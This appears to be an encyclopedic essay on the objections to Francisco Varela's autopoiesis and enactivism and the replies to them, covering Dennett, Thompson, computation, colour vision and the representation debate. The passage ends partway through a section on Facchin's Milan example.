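# Objections to Francisco Varela's Enactivism and Theory of Autopoiesis, and the Replies

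## What Varela claimed about life and mind

Francisco Varela (1946–2001) was a Chilean biologist and neuroscientist who spent the last part of his career in Paris. He is known mainly for two ideas. Autopoiesis, which he developed in Santiago in the early 1970s with the biologist Humberto Maturana, is the theory that what makes a thing alive is being a network of processes that keeps producing itself. Enactivism, which he launched in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, is a theory of mind according to which an organism brings forth a meaningful world through its bodily activity, rather than computing over inner representations of a world given in advance.

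Cognitive scientists and philosophers have attacked both enactivism and the theory of autopoiesis. Some find the terms empty, and some think that minds need computation and representation after all. Others doubt that a theory of the cell can explain thinking, let alone society, and Varela himself shared the doubt about society. These objections target different claims, which are easy to confuse.

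### The view Varela opposed

In the 1970s and 1980s most cognitive scientists took the mind to be a kind of computer. Their view, called cognitivism, was that thinking is computation over inner symbols that represent the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes a system that receives a problem as input, encodes it in symbols, transforms the symbols according to rules, and outputs a solution.

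Here, a representation is an inner state that stands in for something and carries content about it, which may be accurate or inaccurate. A delivery robot's stored floor plan, for example, represents its building. If the plan shows a door where there is now a wall, the plan is wrong, so the robot will drive into the wall.

The psychologist David Marr's work on vision is typical of this way of thinking. Marr treated seeing as "inverse optics", in which the visual system works back from the light reaching the eye to the properties of external objects. Such work assumes a division between external objects that exist independently and internal representations of them in the mind or brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1993) described this as the normal assumption among cognitive scientists in his *Review of F. Varela, E. Thompson and E. Rosch, The Embodied Mind*. Varela rejected the division,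 and his argument against it began with the cell.

### Autopoiesis and the cell

Scientists tend to define life with lists. Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, divides these into lists of ingredients (molecules and reactions) and lists of typical behaviour, such as metabolism, growth and self-replication. Maturana and Varela instead looked for an organisation, meaning the set of relations that makes a thing the kind of thing it is. A thing's structure, the actual parts and relations that realise its organisation in a particular case, can change from minute to minute while the organisation stays the same.

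The definition that Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, gave has two conditions. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and these components

1. continuously regenerate, through their interactions, the network of processes that produced them; and
2. make the system a concrete unit in the space where they exist, by fixing the limits within which the network operates.

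A living cell is the model case. Nutrients enter through the membrane, and reactions inside the cell turn them into the cell's own components, including the catalysts that drive further reactions and the molecules that form the membrane. The membrane keeps the reacting molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue, and the reactions replace the membrane as it decays. Because neither could last without the other, Varela called the arrangement a "bootstrap" in *The Emergent Self*, an interview from 1995. The cell still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings all the time. Luisi (2015), in *What is life*, compares the cell to a factory engaged in its own maintenance.

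A running car is also a chain of processes, but it is not autopoietic, because those processes do not make its pistons or doors, which were made in a factory. Maturana and Varela called such systems allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves. A crystal is not autopoietic either, because the relations that define it are fixed positions in a lattice and involve no production.

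Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, used a computer model, one of the earliest of its kind, to examine whether anything simpler than a bacterium could meet the definition. As Varela (1997) later described it in *Patterns of Life*, substrate particles and a few catalysts move at random on a two-dimensional grid. Substrate turns into link particles, which join into chains and eventually decay. Substrate passes through a chain easily, link particles hardly at all, and catalysts never. In the runs Varela described, a chain closed into a loop. When a segment of the loop decayed, the loop could repair itself because it had kept the catalysts and spare link particles inside, close to the gap.

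Maturana and Varela claimed that autopoiesis is necessary and sufficient for a physical system to be alive. Their definition of life does not include reproduction. Varela granted that life on Earth could not have lasted without reproduction, but argued that a unit must exist before it can be copied.

Maturana and Varela also denied that autopoietic systems have inputs and outputs. Outside events perturb a cell, and the cell compensates or falls apart. An observer may still call the perturbation an input and the response an output, and this works well for many purposes. But they argued that such a description treats the cell as if it were a car, and so leaves out the organisation that makes it a cell.

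### Autonomy, closure and coupling

Varela built *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) around autonomy, a wider notion than autopoiesis that he needed to cover systems such as brains and ant colonies, which have no membrane of their own making. By his definition, reproduced in Whitaker's *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (2003), a system is autonomous when its processes form a network in which they depend on one another for their generation and realisation, and when they mark the system off as a recognisable unit in whatever domain they occur. Autopoiesis also requires the system to produce its own material parts, so it is one form of autonomy among several.

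Varela called the closed dependence operational closure (in 1979 he still wrote "organizational closure"). "Closure" here means that the processes enable one another in a circle, though the word misleads people into thinking the system is sealed off. A plant cannot live without sunlight, but no process in the plant makes the sun shine, so sunlight acts on the closed network from outside.

In the nervous system, the circle runs through movement. Neurons drive muscles, the resulting movement changes what the senses pick up, and that change alters the neurons' activity. The circle sustains a pattern of activity, and Varela concluded from it that the brain does not process information in the sense that a computer does. In *Autonomy and Emergence*, a chapter of *Mind in Life*, Thompson (2007) gives the insect colony as another case of autonomy without autopoiesis, because its boundary is social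 and territorial.

How does a system closed in this way deal with what lies outside it? Thompson borrows an answer from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how the state of a thing changes over time. Two systems are coupled when the state of each figures as a parameter in the other's law of change. With *x* for the state of the organism and *y* for the state of its surroundings, one can write this as

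*dx/dt = f(x; y)* and *dy/dt = g(y; x)*.

The surroundings influence how the organism changes only through *f*, which depends on how the organism is built. For example, the same chemical can feed one species and poison another.

Structural coupling is a long history of interactions in which a system and its surroundings change each other while the system keeps its organisation. The two gradually come to fit each other, much as a boot and a foot do when the leather stretches and the skin hardens.

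### The bacterium and the sugar

Varela's favourite illustration is a bacterium in water where sugar is more concentrated in one direction than in another. As Thompson (2004) describes in *Life and mind*, the cell tumbles until it finds a heading that brings it more sugar, then swims forward. Receptors in its membrane detect the sugar and rotating flagella propel it, so what it senses and how it moves depend on each other.

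Nothing in the molecular structure of sucrose makes it a nutrient. It is a nutrient only in relation to an organism whose metabolism can use it to stay alive. For Varela, sucrose has "no food significance" until a bacterium swims towards it and sustains itself by digesting it.

He therefore distinguished an organism's *environment* from its *world*, which biologists usually treat as the same thing. The environment is what an observer describes in physical and chemical terms, without reference to the organism. The world is that environment as it matters to the organism. Varela called whatever the world has beyond the environment a "surplus of signification", and he held that the organism supplies it.

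Varela wrote that the organism has to provide relevance "ex nihilo", out of nothing, because the significance does not exist beforehand. The organism still cannot supply whatever significance it likes. Sucrose does form gradients and cross membranes, and Varela says explicitly that the bacterium's world is built on such regularities. His claim about relevance is that only some of the countless physical facts around a cell affect its survival, and which ones do depends on the kind of cell.

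### Three questions about cognition

Varela used the term "enaction" for cognition understood as bringing forth a meaningful world through a history of structural coupling. *The Embodied Mind* defines enaction by giving cognitivist and enactivist answers to the same three questions, and Dennett's review presents these answers side by side.

Cognitivists define cognition as information processing, the manipulation of symbols according to rules. Enactivists define it as "a history of structural coupling that brings forth a world". A bacterium brings forth a simple world, and animals with more complicated bodies bring forth more complicated ones. Varela's main example was colour, which he had studied in birds. Fish, birds, mammals and insects have evolved colour vision with different numbers of dimensions, so we cannot rank the species by how finely they distinguish a single set of colours.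 He concluded that the colours an animal sees depend on its nervous system as well as on light and surfaces.

The cognitivist says cognition can work through any device that can hold and manipulate discrete symbols, so silicon would serve as well as neurons. The device responds only to the physical form of the symbols, not their meaning, much as a pocket calculator adds correctly without knowing what a number is. The enactivist says cognition works through a network of many interconnected sensorimotor subnetworks, each of which links sensing with moving. These links run through a particular body, so the body helps explain what the animal can perceive and do.

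The last question is *how one knows that a cognitive system is functioning adequately*. The cognitivist standard is intuitive. The symbols should appropriately represent some aspect of the real world, and the processing should solve the problem the system was given. The enactivist standard is less intuitive. A system functions well when it becomes part of an existing world, as the young of every species do, or when it shapes a new one, as happens over evolutionary history. A newborn foal that gets to its feet and finds milk, for example, has joined a world in which horses already live. By this standard, the foal is functioning well because it can carry on living, and the accuracy of its representations is irrelevant.

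### From a cell that makes itself to a cell that knows

The boldest of the claims predates the word "enaction". Maturana wrote in 1970 that "living as a process is a process of cognition", and he meant it of all organisms, with or without a nervous system. Varela later preferred to say that living is sense-making, the activity of treating things as good or bad for oneself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, the term goes back to a talk he gave in 1981, though it never appears in *The Embodied Mind*. Thompson turned the idea into an argument with five steps:

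1. **Life is autopoiesis.** A boundary, a network of reactions inside it, and the network's production of both itself and the boundary are necessary and sufficient for minimal life.
2. **Autopoiesis produces a self.** Operational closure gives rise to an individual, in the form of a living body that marks itself off from everything else.
3. **A self brings a world with it.** Once there is such an individual, there is also a range of interactions proper to it.
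4. **To have a self and a world is to make sense of the environment.** The organism's world is the sense it makes of its surroundings, a place where some things attract and others repel.
5. **Sense-making is cognition.** Thompson means cognition in a minimal sense: sensing and moving in ways that keep the organism viable.

The first step is a definition of life, which a biologist with no interest in minds might reject. The second and third are claims that one thing brings about another. The last two are identity claims, and the final one depends heavily on how broadly one defines "cognition".

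Varela's own writing concentrates on the step from self to world. A cell is always running short of something, because metabolites get used up and membranes tear. Each breakdown triggers activity that supplies what is missing, and what is missing determines what matters to the cell. Varela insisted that this account does not assume a purpose, since it follows from the circular logic of autopoiesis. He also claimed that it explains where intentionality comes from, the philosophers' term for the way mental states are directed at things.

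Enactivists read the slogan "living is cognition" in two ways. Some take it to mean that life and cognition are the same thing. Others take it to mean only that all living things are cognitive, which leaves open whether something that is not alive could be cognitive too. Neither reading implies that bacteria are conscious. Thompson holds that sense-making shows an organism's autonomy but does not necessarily involve experience.

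In *Patterns of Life* Varela also named two consequences of his view that he thought could prove him wrong if they were false. The first is that nobody will properly understand a level of life without finding the process that gives it its identity, so theories that only reproduce a function will fail. The second is that a simulation of life can help researchers but cannot itself be life, because that identity is inseparable from a bodily history.

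### Who answers for Varela

Varela died in May 2001, and other people wrote many of the replies to his critics. Thompson is the most prominent. Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity to the account, meaning an organism's ability to detect and correct its drift towards the limits of its survival. He and Hanne De Jaegher extended sense-making to what people do together, which they called "participatory sense-making". All three have revised Varela's ideas as well as defended them, but they keep close to his texts. Di Paolo and Thompson prepared the annotated edition of *Principles of Biological Autonomy* that Mind & Life Europe lists for 2025. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold a separate position, "radical" enactivism. They also reject representation in basic minds, but they deny that simple organisms bring forth meaning.

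## Whether enaction and autopoiesis say anything new

Critics who call Varela's vocabulary vague often combine two arguments. Some think "autopoietic" is only a new word for "living". Others accept that organisms help to make their worlds, but doubt that this matters for the study of perception. The two arguments need separate answers, because a defence of autopoiesis doesn't address the second.

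### The substitution test

Varela's 1995 interview appeared in John Brockman's book *The Third Culture*, in which scientists comment on one another's ideas. One commentator was Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media. Langton complained that when he tried to identify what Varela added to the discussion, he couldn't. A friend of his had replaced "autopoietic system" with "living system" throughout one of Varela's papers, and this changed nothing except that several statements became tautologies.

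The argument is that "autopoietic" is uninformative because Varela's paper lost nothing when "living" replaced it. This assumes that a paper should lose something when an ordinary word replaces an informative technical term.

The tautologies are a problem for this argument. "Water is H2O" also becomes a tautology if we replace "H2O" with "water", but the original sentence reports a discovery. Maturana and Varela's central claim, that living systems are autopoietic systems, was likewise meant to tell us what makes a thing alive, and replacing "autopoietic" with "living" removes that information. Langton does have a point about the sentences that survive the substitution unchanged, because they don't depend on the definition and Varela could have written "living" instead.

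Another reply is that "autopoiesis" is not an empty word, because a definition of life that uses it can be wrong. Thompson (2011) argued that "bare autopoiesis" is not enough for life. Self-production alone does not make more sugar better for a bacterium than less, and the cell also needs adaptivity for that difference to matter. If Thompson is right, something could be autopoietic without being alive, so the two terms in Langton's test are not interchangeable. But this defence contradicts Maturana and Varela's claim that autopoiesis is sufficient for life as well as necessary.

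The biologists in Brockman's book gave mixed verdicts. Stuart Kauffman thought Maturana and Varela were right about autopoiesis, and offered his own models of molecules that catalyse one another's formation as its clearest formal example. He also said that a tied-down molecular biologist would find it all "airy-fairy, flaky stuff", and that experimentalists would not see what experiment to do next. Lynn Margulis thought autopoiesis reflected a deep understanding of how living systems maintain themselves, but found that Varela often talked "a language I don't understand at all". Kauffman's remark about the next experiment is the most damaging, because a clear definition can still be useless in a laboratory.

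### Does autopoiesis go beyond cell theory?

Dennett (2011) questioned the usefulness of autopoiesis in *Shall we tango?*, a commentary on Thompson's book *Mind in Life*. He argued that the theory is almost the same as the chemoton theory of the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who described a minimal cell with a metabolism, a membrane and a molecule that carries heredity. In Dennett's view, both are deeper and more general versions of the cell theory biologists already had. He argued that a mainstream cell biologist would learn nothing in particular from autopoiesis, and that it predicts nothing earlier theorists had not understood and solves none of their puzzles.

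In *Reply to Commentaries*, Thompson (2011) answered that cell theory makes only two claims: the cell is the basic unit of living things, and all cells come from earlier cells. Neither claim explains what organisation makes a cell an individual, what network of processes could realise that organisation, or how it could assemble itself from simpler parts. The second claim also cannot explain how the first cell arose. Thompson agreed that autopoiesis resembles the chemoton, and added a third similar theory, the "metabolism-repair systems" of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He thought all three addressed a problem that Darwinian biologists had missed.

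Thompson has the stronger argument here. When several theorists arrive at the same problem and cell theory does not solve it, the problem is probably real. But the resemblance between their theories also suggests that biologists could have managed without the word "autopoiesis", since Gánti's model covers much of what autopoiesis does and also includes heredity.

Thompson is less convincing on prediction. He pointed to research that the theory had guided, such as chemists' work on autocatalytic micelles, tiny clusters of soap-like molecules that promote the formation of more clusters and serve as models of early cells. He also cited much work in artificial life. But he listed fields and papers without describing any prediction that had come true. Dennett had challenged him to match the success of the "evolutionary arms race", the idea that predators and prey drive each other's evolution.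 Thompson replied that the arms race is a metaphor, and that the predictions come from mathematical models of the interacting species. By that standard, autopoiesis predicts nothing by itself either, and any successful predictions come from the models that chemists and programmers built with it in mind.

They also disagreed about boundaries. Thompson had written that a cell creates the boundary that separates it from the surrounding molecules. Dennett listed awkward cases: membranes let some things through, there are transition zones, and a cell that enters another cell may be an invader or an ally. Thompson replied that he had never meant only a physical membrane, and that the system must produce and regulate its own "functional boundary", whatever the material. This answers Dennett's cases, but it makes it harder to say which systems fail the definition. Thompson left open whether multicellular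 organisms, or even the Earth's ecosphere, are autopoietic in the full sense.

### The computer model and its missing rule

The 1974 computer model, in which a chain of link particles closes into a loop and repairs itself, is a good test of Thompson's reply. Varela and the engineer Barry McMullin described rebuilding the model in a 1997 paper, *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis*. When they followed the published rules, the loop could not maintain itself. The spare link particles inside it bonded with one another and could no longer move, so too few were free to fill a gap when a segment decayed.

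McMullin and Varela then found that the original program contained a rule the 1974 paper had left out. The rule stopped loose link particles near a chain from bonding with one another. With it restored, the particles stayed loose, and the loop could mend itself again.

The model supports Thompson's claim that autopoiesis has guided research, but it does not meet Dennett's demand for a new biological prediction. How a self-made boundary stays in repair is a real question with a surprising answer, and the statement that all cells come from cells would not have led anyone to ask it. However, the definition of autopoiesis did not reveal the missing rule. McMullin and Varela learned of it by running a program and reading old code. The rule governs particles on a grid, so it is not yet a prediction about any living cell.

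### Does the environment hold still?

Dennett's argument about "bringing forth a world" is more generous, because he accepts much of what Varela says. In his 1993 review of *The Embodied Mind*, Dennett noted that the book leans on the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who objected to biologists treating the environment as a ready-made set of problems for organisms to solve. Dennett's reply runs as follows:

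1. Organisms do shape their environments. The chemical composition of the atmosphere, for example, is partly a product of life.
2. These changes mostly build up over evolutionary time. What organisms do locally usually makes no significant difference to the atmosphere.
3. A scientist may treat as constant anything that does not change appreciably during the process under study.
4. Perceiving is quick by comparison, so a scientist who studies it may usually treat the environment as fixed.

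Under this conclusion, enaction remains true over the long run. Dennett asked whether the correction plays much of a role in ongoing research once everyone has accepted it. He thought Marr's "inverse optics" does oversimplify, but possibly harmlessly.

The second premise is not true of everything. In *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, Thompson (2025) appeals to niche construction, the process by which organisms modify their own and each other's surroundings. He stresses that it happens during development as well as evolution, and his examples include nests, dams and trails. A beaver that builds a dam soon lives beside a new pond, so a study of how beavers find their way about should not treat the pond as a constant. However, the main example in *The Embodied Mind* was colour, and the premise looks much safer there.

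### Colour as the test case

Thompson, Palacios and Varela (1992), in *Ways of coloring*, used the colour vision of different species to argue against both objectivists, who hold that colour is in the object, and subjectivists, who hold that it is in the head. Thompson and his co-authors wanted an account that included both the animal's experience and its way of life. They rejected the idea, common in computational work on vision, that seeing "recovers" features that are already there regardless of what the animal can sense and do. They proposed instead that vision guides activity in an environment that is largely determined by that activity.

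*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1992) printed the article with 33 commentaries, some of which defended the old positions. E. W. Averill's was titled "A limited objectivism defended", and J. A. McGilvray's was titled "Colors really are only in the head". P. R. Kinnear asked, in the title of another, whether "color enactivism" was a return to Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who argued that the mind contributes to the form of the world we experience. This question raises a different doubt about novelty, because an idea that is new to vision science may be old in philosophy.

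Dennett's (1992) commentary, *Hitting the Nail on the Head*, made an argument about time scales that he repeated a year later. He agreed that colours and colour vision evolved together, but said that an animal's looking hardly ever changes the colour of what it looks at. If a monkey and a pigeon look at the same red fruit, neither changes how the fruit's skin reflects light, so an experimenter can treat the reflectance as fixed for the length of a session.

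But the enactivist's point about colour holds even if the reflectance never changes. Pigeons' colour vision has more dimensions than monkeys', so light from the same fruit has a different place among the colours each animal can distinguish, even if neither the fruit nor the animals change. Thompson's 2025 paper distinguishes causing something from constituting it, which means being part of what makes it what it is. An animal's capacities help to constitute the colours it sees, as having a buyer helps to constitute a sale. Dennett's argument is about causes, so it does not count against this claim. *Ways of coloring* was partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because its talk of activity that determines the environment sounds very much like a claim about causes.

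Dennett conceded most of this in the rest of his commentary. He suggested that the shade of red a fruit turns when it ripens may depend less on the chemistry of sugar formation than on which light-sensitive pigments were available in the eyes of the animals that eat it. He criticised objectivism for discouraging such hypotheses. He also imagined a harmless species that mimics a bright red poisonous one using a different microscopic surface structure. If the two match in the conditions that matter to predators, Dennett would count them as the same colour, even though their surfaces differ and would not match in every light.

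It follows that any definition of colour must include the perceivers, and Dennett accepted that any such definition will be circular. He thought an enactive account could explain everything about colour that needs explaining, with no mysterious private qualities left over. A year later he asked whether the enactivist correction makes any difference to research. The fruit hypothesis is an example of such a difference, so he had already conceded a lot. But it is a hypothesis about evolution, and someone measuring which wavelengths a pigeon can tell apart will still decide in advance which lights to show it.

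Colour is also the easy case, because philosophers have long called it a "secondary quality", one that depends on perceivers for its appearance, and contrasted it with "primary" qualities such as shape. Thompson rejects this contrast, and here enactivism is more distinctive. He draws on the sensorimotor theory of the philosopher Alva Noë and the psychologist Kevin O'Regan, which holds that a line counts as straight for a perceiver because stimulation stays the same as the eyes move along it. He also cites experiments by Mark Wexler in which people judged depth and shape differently depending on whether they produced a change in the visual scene by moving or received the same change passively.

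Wexler's result is good evidence against the view that the perceiver's activity matters only over evolutionary time. But it does not settle whether shapes are fixed independently of the perceiver. A cognitivist can say that they are, and that the brain uses its own motor commands as extra evidence about them. Dennett's concessions about colour therefore do not extend to shape, and the more surprising enactivist claim still needs a separate argument.

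### Revolution or reform

Varela wanted to replace cognitivism. His friend Dennett called himself "in one sense his worst enemy", because Varela was a revolutionary and Dennett was a reformer. In *The Third Culture*, Dennett explained that a revolutionary has to believe the establishment is beyond repair, and he thought this led Varela to strain to make the traditional views "too wrong". Dennett (1992), *Review of Varela et al. & Edelman*, a piece for *New Scientist*, praised the "considerable useful originality" with which *The Embodied Mind* posed the basic questions of cognitive science. But Dennett thought ordinary cognitive science could absorb the book's lessons and carry on, partly because he expected representation to return once researchers studied more complicated creatures.

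Thompson declined the label of revolutionary in 2011. He wrote that it had suited Varela, who saw himself as a radical Chilean up against an English-speaking orthodoxy. But by 2011 there were several coexisting approaches to the mind and no single orthodoxy to overthrow. Thompson granted, as Maturana and Varela had, that it is often useful to describe an organism by its inputs and outputs, though he too thought that this hides its organisation. He also suspected Dennett of using the word "reformer" to avoid the argument, by claiming to have already allowed for the rival view and then changing nothing.

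Thompson has still not become a reformer in Dennett's sense. In 2025 he presented enaction as a way out of a "hopeless representationalism". His main target was predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and that we experience only the contents of its model. He argues that if this were true, scientists would know the brain itself only as part of the model, and the theory would undermine its own physical basis. Defenders can reply that scientists infer the existence of many things they never experience directly. Whether or not Thompson is right, he is attacking cognitivism's philosophical foundations, and scientists can continue their research for a long time while philosophers dispute them.

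In *Putting down the revolt* (2022), Russell Meyer and Nick Brancazio emphasize this gap between philosophy and practice. They apply the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which scientists abandon a framework after it has repeatedly failed to solve problems they themselves consider urgent. Cognitivists are in no such crisis. Enactivists often point out that cognitivism leaves consciousness unexplained, but some cognitivists never thought it was their job to explain it. Meyer and Brancazio compare the complaint to calling a car defective because it does not fly.

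They also use a well-known experiment on children to examine whether enactivists offer better explanations. A doll puts a toy somewhere and leaves the room, and a second doll moves the toy. When asked where the first doll will look when it returns, children under four typically choose the new location, while older children choose the old one. Cognitivists conclude that children of about four acquire the ability to infer what other people believe. Some enactivists argue that we usually perceive other people's intentions directly as we deal with them. On their account, the younger children already do this well, and the older ones have merely learned the social and linguistic skill of giving reasons for what others do.

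Both explanations fit the results. Meyer and Brancazio conclude that each side prefers its own explanation because of what it already assumes cognition is. They also don't think enactivists can win the argument by calling their view simpler or truer to experience, since cognitivists need not share those preferences. They recommend treating enactivism as a "philosophy of nature", a general picture that connects the findings of different sciences and may eventually lead to new research.

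This is a strong case against announcing a revolution, but a weaker one against enactivism. The absence of a crisis means that cognitivists have no pressing reason to abandon their view, but it does not show that they are right. If the evidence favours neither side, it does not support cognitivism either. Meyer and Brancazio also make a more practical criticism, close to Kauffman's, that enactivists still lack a comprehensive account of how to explain the mind's various capacities and study them empirically.

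Enactivists and cognitivists may not be competing. Aizawa (2014), in *The Enactivist Revolution*, points out that cognitive scientists have traditionally used "cognition" to mean something inside the organism that helps cause its behaviour. Maturana defined it as the behaviour itself, so long as it bears on the organism's self-maintenance. Two of his successors, Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, accept that falling downstairs can be cognitive, provided the fall triggers a change in muscle tone that limits the damage. An enactivist who uses "cognition" for this kind of behaviour and says it needs no representations does not contradict a cognitivist who says that cognition in the traditional sense needs them. Aizawa adds that not all enactivists use the word this way. Those who do, he argues, must either leave the traditional problems alone or offer their own account of what inside an organism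 produces its behaviour.

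## Computation, representation and abstract thought

Much of Varela's view of what goes on inside an animal was negative. He denied both that the nervous system processes information as a computer does and that it works by representing the world. Critics can contest each denial separately, because a system might compute without representing anything.

### The argument from closure

Varela's case against computation rests on operational closure. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, reconstruct it mainly from Thompson's later wording. It runs roughly as follows:

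1. A computer receives inputs that specify what it should do, transforms them, and delivers outputs.
2. A nervous system is operationally closed, because sensing and moving depend on each other.
3. A closed system has no inputs or outputs of this kind, because its own structure determines how it responds to outside events.
4. So a nervous system is not a computer.

Thompson contrasts a living cell with a cash machine, which people control from outside. He adds that autonomous systems lack inputs and outputs only "in the usual sense". Light still reaches the eye, but it does not determine what the brain does.

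Villalobos and Dewhurst reply that a computer can be closed in the same way. They begin with a thermostat. If its sensor is in one house and its radiator in another, the system is open, because the sensor affects the radiator but not vice versa. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the air, and the warmer air changes what the sensor does next. This circuit has no beginning or end of its own, though the householder may still call the temperature an input and the heating an output.

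Villalobos and Dewhurst then turn to the Turing machine, the simple computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. A head reads a symbol on a tape, and fixed rules determine whether it rewrites the symbol, moves along the tape or changes its internal state. Turing had in mind a person calculating on paper, so they follow A. J. Wells in treating the tape as the machine's environment. What the head writes then affects what it later reads, which in turn affects what it writes. An ordinary Turing machine is closed because it reads from and writes on the same tape. It would be open if it read from one tape and wrote on another.

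The machine's own structure also determines how it responds. When it reads a "0" on the tape, one machine may write a "1" and move up, while a differently built machine may leave the symbol alone and move down. Maturana thought every physical system was like this. His own example was a tape recorder, which we trigger by pressing a button but do not instruct.

If a Turing machine has both features, neither can show that brains do not compute. Enactivists now also require an autonomous system to be precarious, meaning that its processes would stop without the network they form. Ordinary computers fail this test, since their power supply does not depend on whether they calculate correctly. Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that calculates where to find the fuel it runs on. They offer it only as a conceptual possibility, but it weakens the closure argument even if nobody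 can build one, because a precarious system might keep itself going by computing.

### Computation without representation

Enactivists also reject computation because they think it requires representation. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Why post-cognitivism does not (necessarily) entail anti-computationalism*, reply that computation need not involve representation. On the account Dewhurst favours, computation is the manipulation of strings of digits by processors. Two digits are of the same type if any given kind of processor treats them the same way, whatever they stand for. For example, a shop till and a football scoreboard could contain the same adding circuit, though its digits stand for money in one and goals in the other.

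Casper and Artese (2020), in *Maintaining coherence in the situated cognition debate*, doubt that enactivists should accept this proposal. They argue that the closed Turing machine suits Maturana's early theory better than current enactivism, which also requires adaptivity. A machine shuffling symbols on a tape does not detect danger and act to avoid it. This is a fair objection to the ordinary Turing machine, but the fuel-seeking one might count as adaptive if it searched harder as its fuel ran low.

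Their point about the body is harder to answer. If only the pattern of digits matters, the same computation could run in neurons or in silicon. Enactivists think a living body contributes to thought in ways no substitute could reproduce, so they would have to give up part of their view to accept this kind of computation.

Casper and Artese also ask what anyone would gain from computation without representation. Cognitivists explain memory and planning by computation over representations. Without representations, they lose their usual explanation of how we think about absent things, and enactivists do not gain one. Villalobos and Dewhurst can reply that they claimed only that computation and autonomy are compatible, and took no position on whether brains compute. But cognitivists think enactivism is weakest at explaining abstract thought.

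### Beyond Brooks's robots

*The Embodied Mind* offered the robots of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, as an example of enactive ideas. The robots had no central planner or stored map. Layers of simple circuits linked their sensors to their motors, so that one layer steered a robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. The robot did not need a model of the room because it could keep sensing the room as it moved.

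Dennett thought Brooks's message was important, but doubted that it would extend far. In his 1993 review he predicted that "something awfully like representation" would creep back in once researchers went beyond the simplest creatures, whether biological or artificial. He gave no detailed argument for this. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio supplied one in *Doing without representing?* (1994), which Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, reconstructs in detail. The argument can be set out in five steps:

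1. Researchers have explained some behaviour without representations, such as that of Brooks's robots and simulated insects. In all these cases, something in the surroundings can guide the behaviour from moment to moment.
2. Other problems are "representation-hungry", because present stimuli seem too little to guide behaviour.
3. Animals and people solve such problems, so they must have the necessary information.
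4. If their surroundings do not supply it, an inner state that stands in for the missing thing is the obvious candidate.
5. Nobody has yet explained how they solve these problems without such states. It is therefore premature to conclude that cognition in general does without representation.

Clark and Toribio describe two kinds of representation-hungry problem. One involves "reasoning about absent, non-existent, or counterfactual states of affairs", such as planning tomorrow's breakfast. The other involves things whose physical signs are "complex and unruly". Facchin's example is the pope's belongings. A ring, a robe and a staff look nothing alike, so we can't tell from any single visible feature that they have the same owner.

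Clark and Toribio's main example is about macaques. A high-ranking female often decides a fight by supporting one side, and she tends to support monkeys that groom her. Other macaques avoid fights with a monkey they have seen grooming such a female, even long after the grooming has stopped. Clark and Toribio say that a good explanation of this behavior will, on the face of it, include a stored memory of the grooming and some representation of the social hierarchy.

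They explicitly allow that some unexpected theory might one day explain such behaviour without representations. But they argue that the successes with robots and insects do not show that this can be done, because the robots and insects were not solving representation-hungry problems. An enactivist therefore cannot refute them merely by showing that representations are not logically necessary.

### Is absence enough?

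Many later writers have treated the argument as a proof that representations are indispensable. Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, attack this stronger version. They imagine a woman who has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years. Someone removes it, but in the dark she does not notice and walks the same curve. Her behaviour now concerns something absent, yet nothing in her has changed. If she did not need a representation of the sideboard while it was there, its removal cannot have given her one.

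Degenaar and Myin's more interesting case is mental imagery. When people picture an object, their eyes tend to move much as they would if they were looking at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. Degenaar and Myin suggest that imagining something may be a partial re-enactment of perceiving it. If perceiving does not require representations, imagining need not either. Most scientists who see imagery as continuous with perception think that both involve representations, so the evidence does not favour either side. But it does suggest that the object's absence does not settle whether imagining requires representations.

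They make a similar argument about things with no single physical sign. Clark had argued that the brain must first convert the varied signs of such a thing into a common inner state, which then stands for what the signs share. They reply that a common effect is not a representation unless something further makes it one. For example, a push, a puff of air and a magnet can all make a piece of iron move, but the movement does not represent any of them.

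These arguments work against anyone who thinks that absence alone proves representation, but they are weaker against Clark and Toribio's actual challenge. The woman in the hallway repeats an old habit, whereas a macaque that has seen one grooming session changes how it treats a particular rival. Seeing the grooming must have caused a lasting change in the monkey. Degenaar and Myin could call this change a new disposition to respond, rather than a stand-in for the grooming. They would then have to explain how the disposition produces the right behaviour in situations the monkey has not met before.

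Farid Zahnoun makes the related objection that the argument from representation-hunger confuses what needs explaining with what explains it. When someone remembers a wedding, their memory is about the wedding. That fact needs explaining, but the explanation need not include a brain state that is also about the wedding. Zahnoun suspects that people find the inference natural because they assume that causes resemble their effects. The warning is useful because it is easy to call memory "representational" and then mistake the label for a discovery about the brain. But Clark and Toribio can accept the warning and still propose inner representations as the best explanation available, and their critics would then need to offer a better one.

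### A traveller in Milan

Facchin replies differently, arguing that the challenge depends on the false assumption that the environment does not generally supply the information needed to deal with things that are absent or have no single sign.

His example is Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral. It is about 60 kilometres away, so she cannot see or hear it. She takes a train to the central station, finds the yellow metro line, counts three stops, gets off at Duomo and climbs the stairs to find the cathedral in front of her. She finds her way using signs, metro maps, her phone or the help of passers-by, because she did not arrive with a map of the route in her head.

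An obvious objection is that Benedetta must still interpret the signs. A newcomer can't tell from the shape of an exit sign where the exit is. She also has to follow the signs to the metro rather than those to the toilets, which seems to require her to keep her destination in mind. Facchin replies that these are questions about what happens inside her. He is arguing only that her surroundings contain the information she needs, which they clearly do, and he does not try to show that she has no representations.

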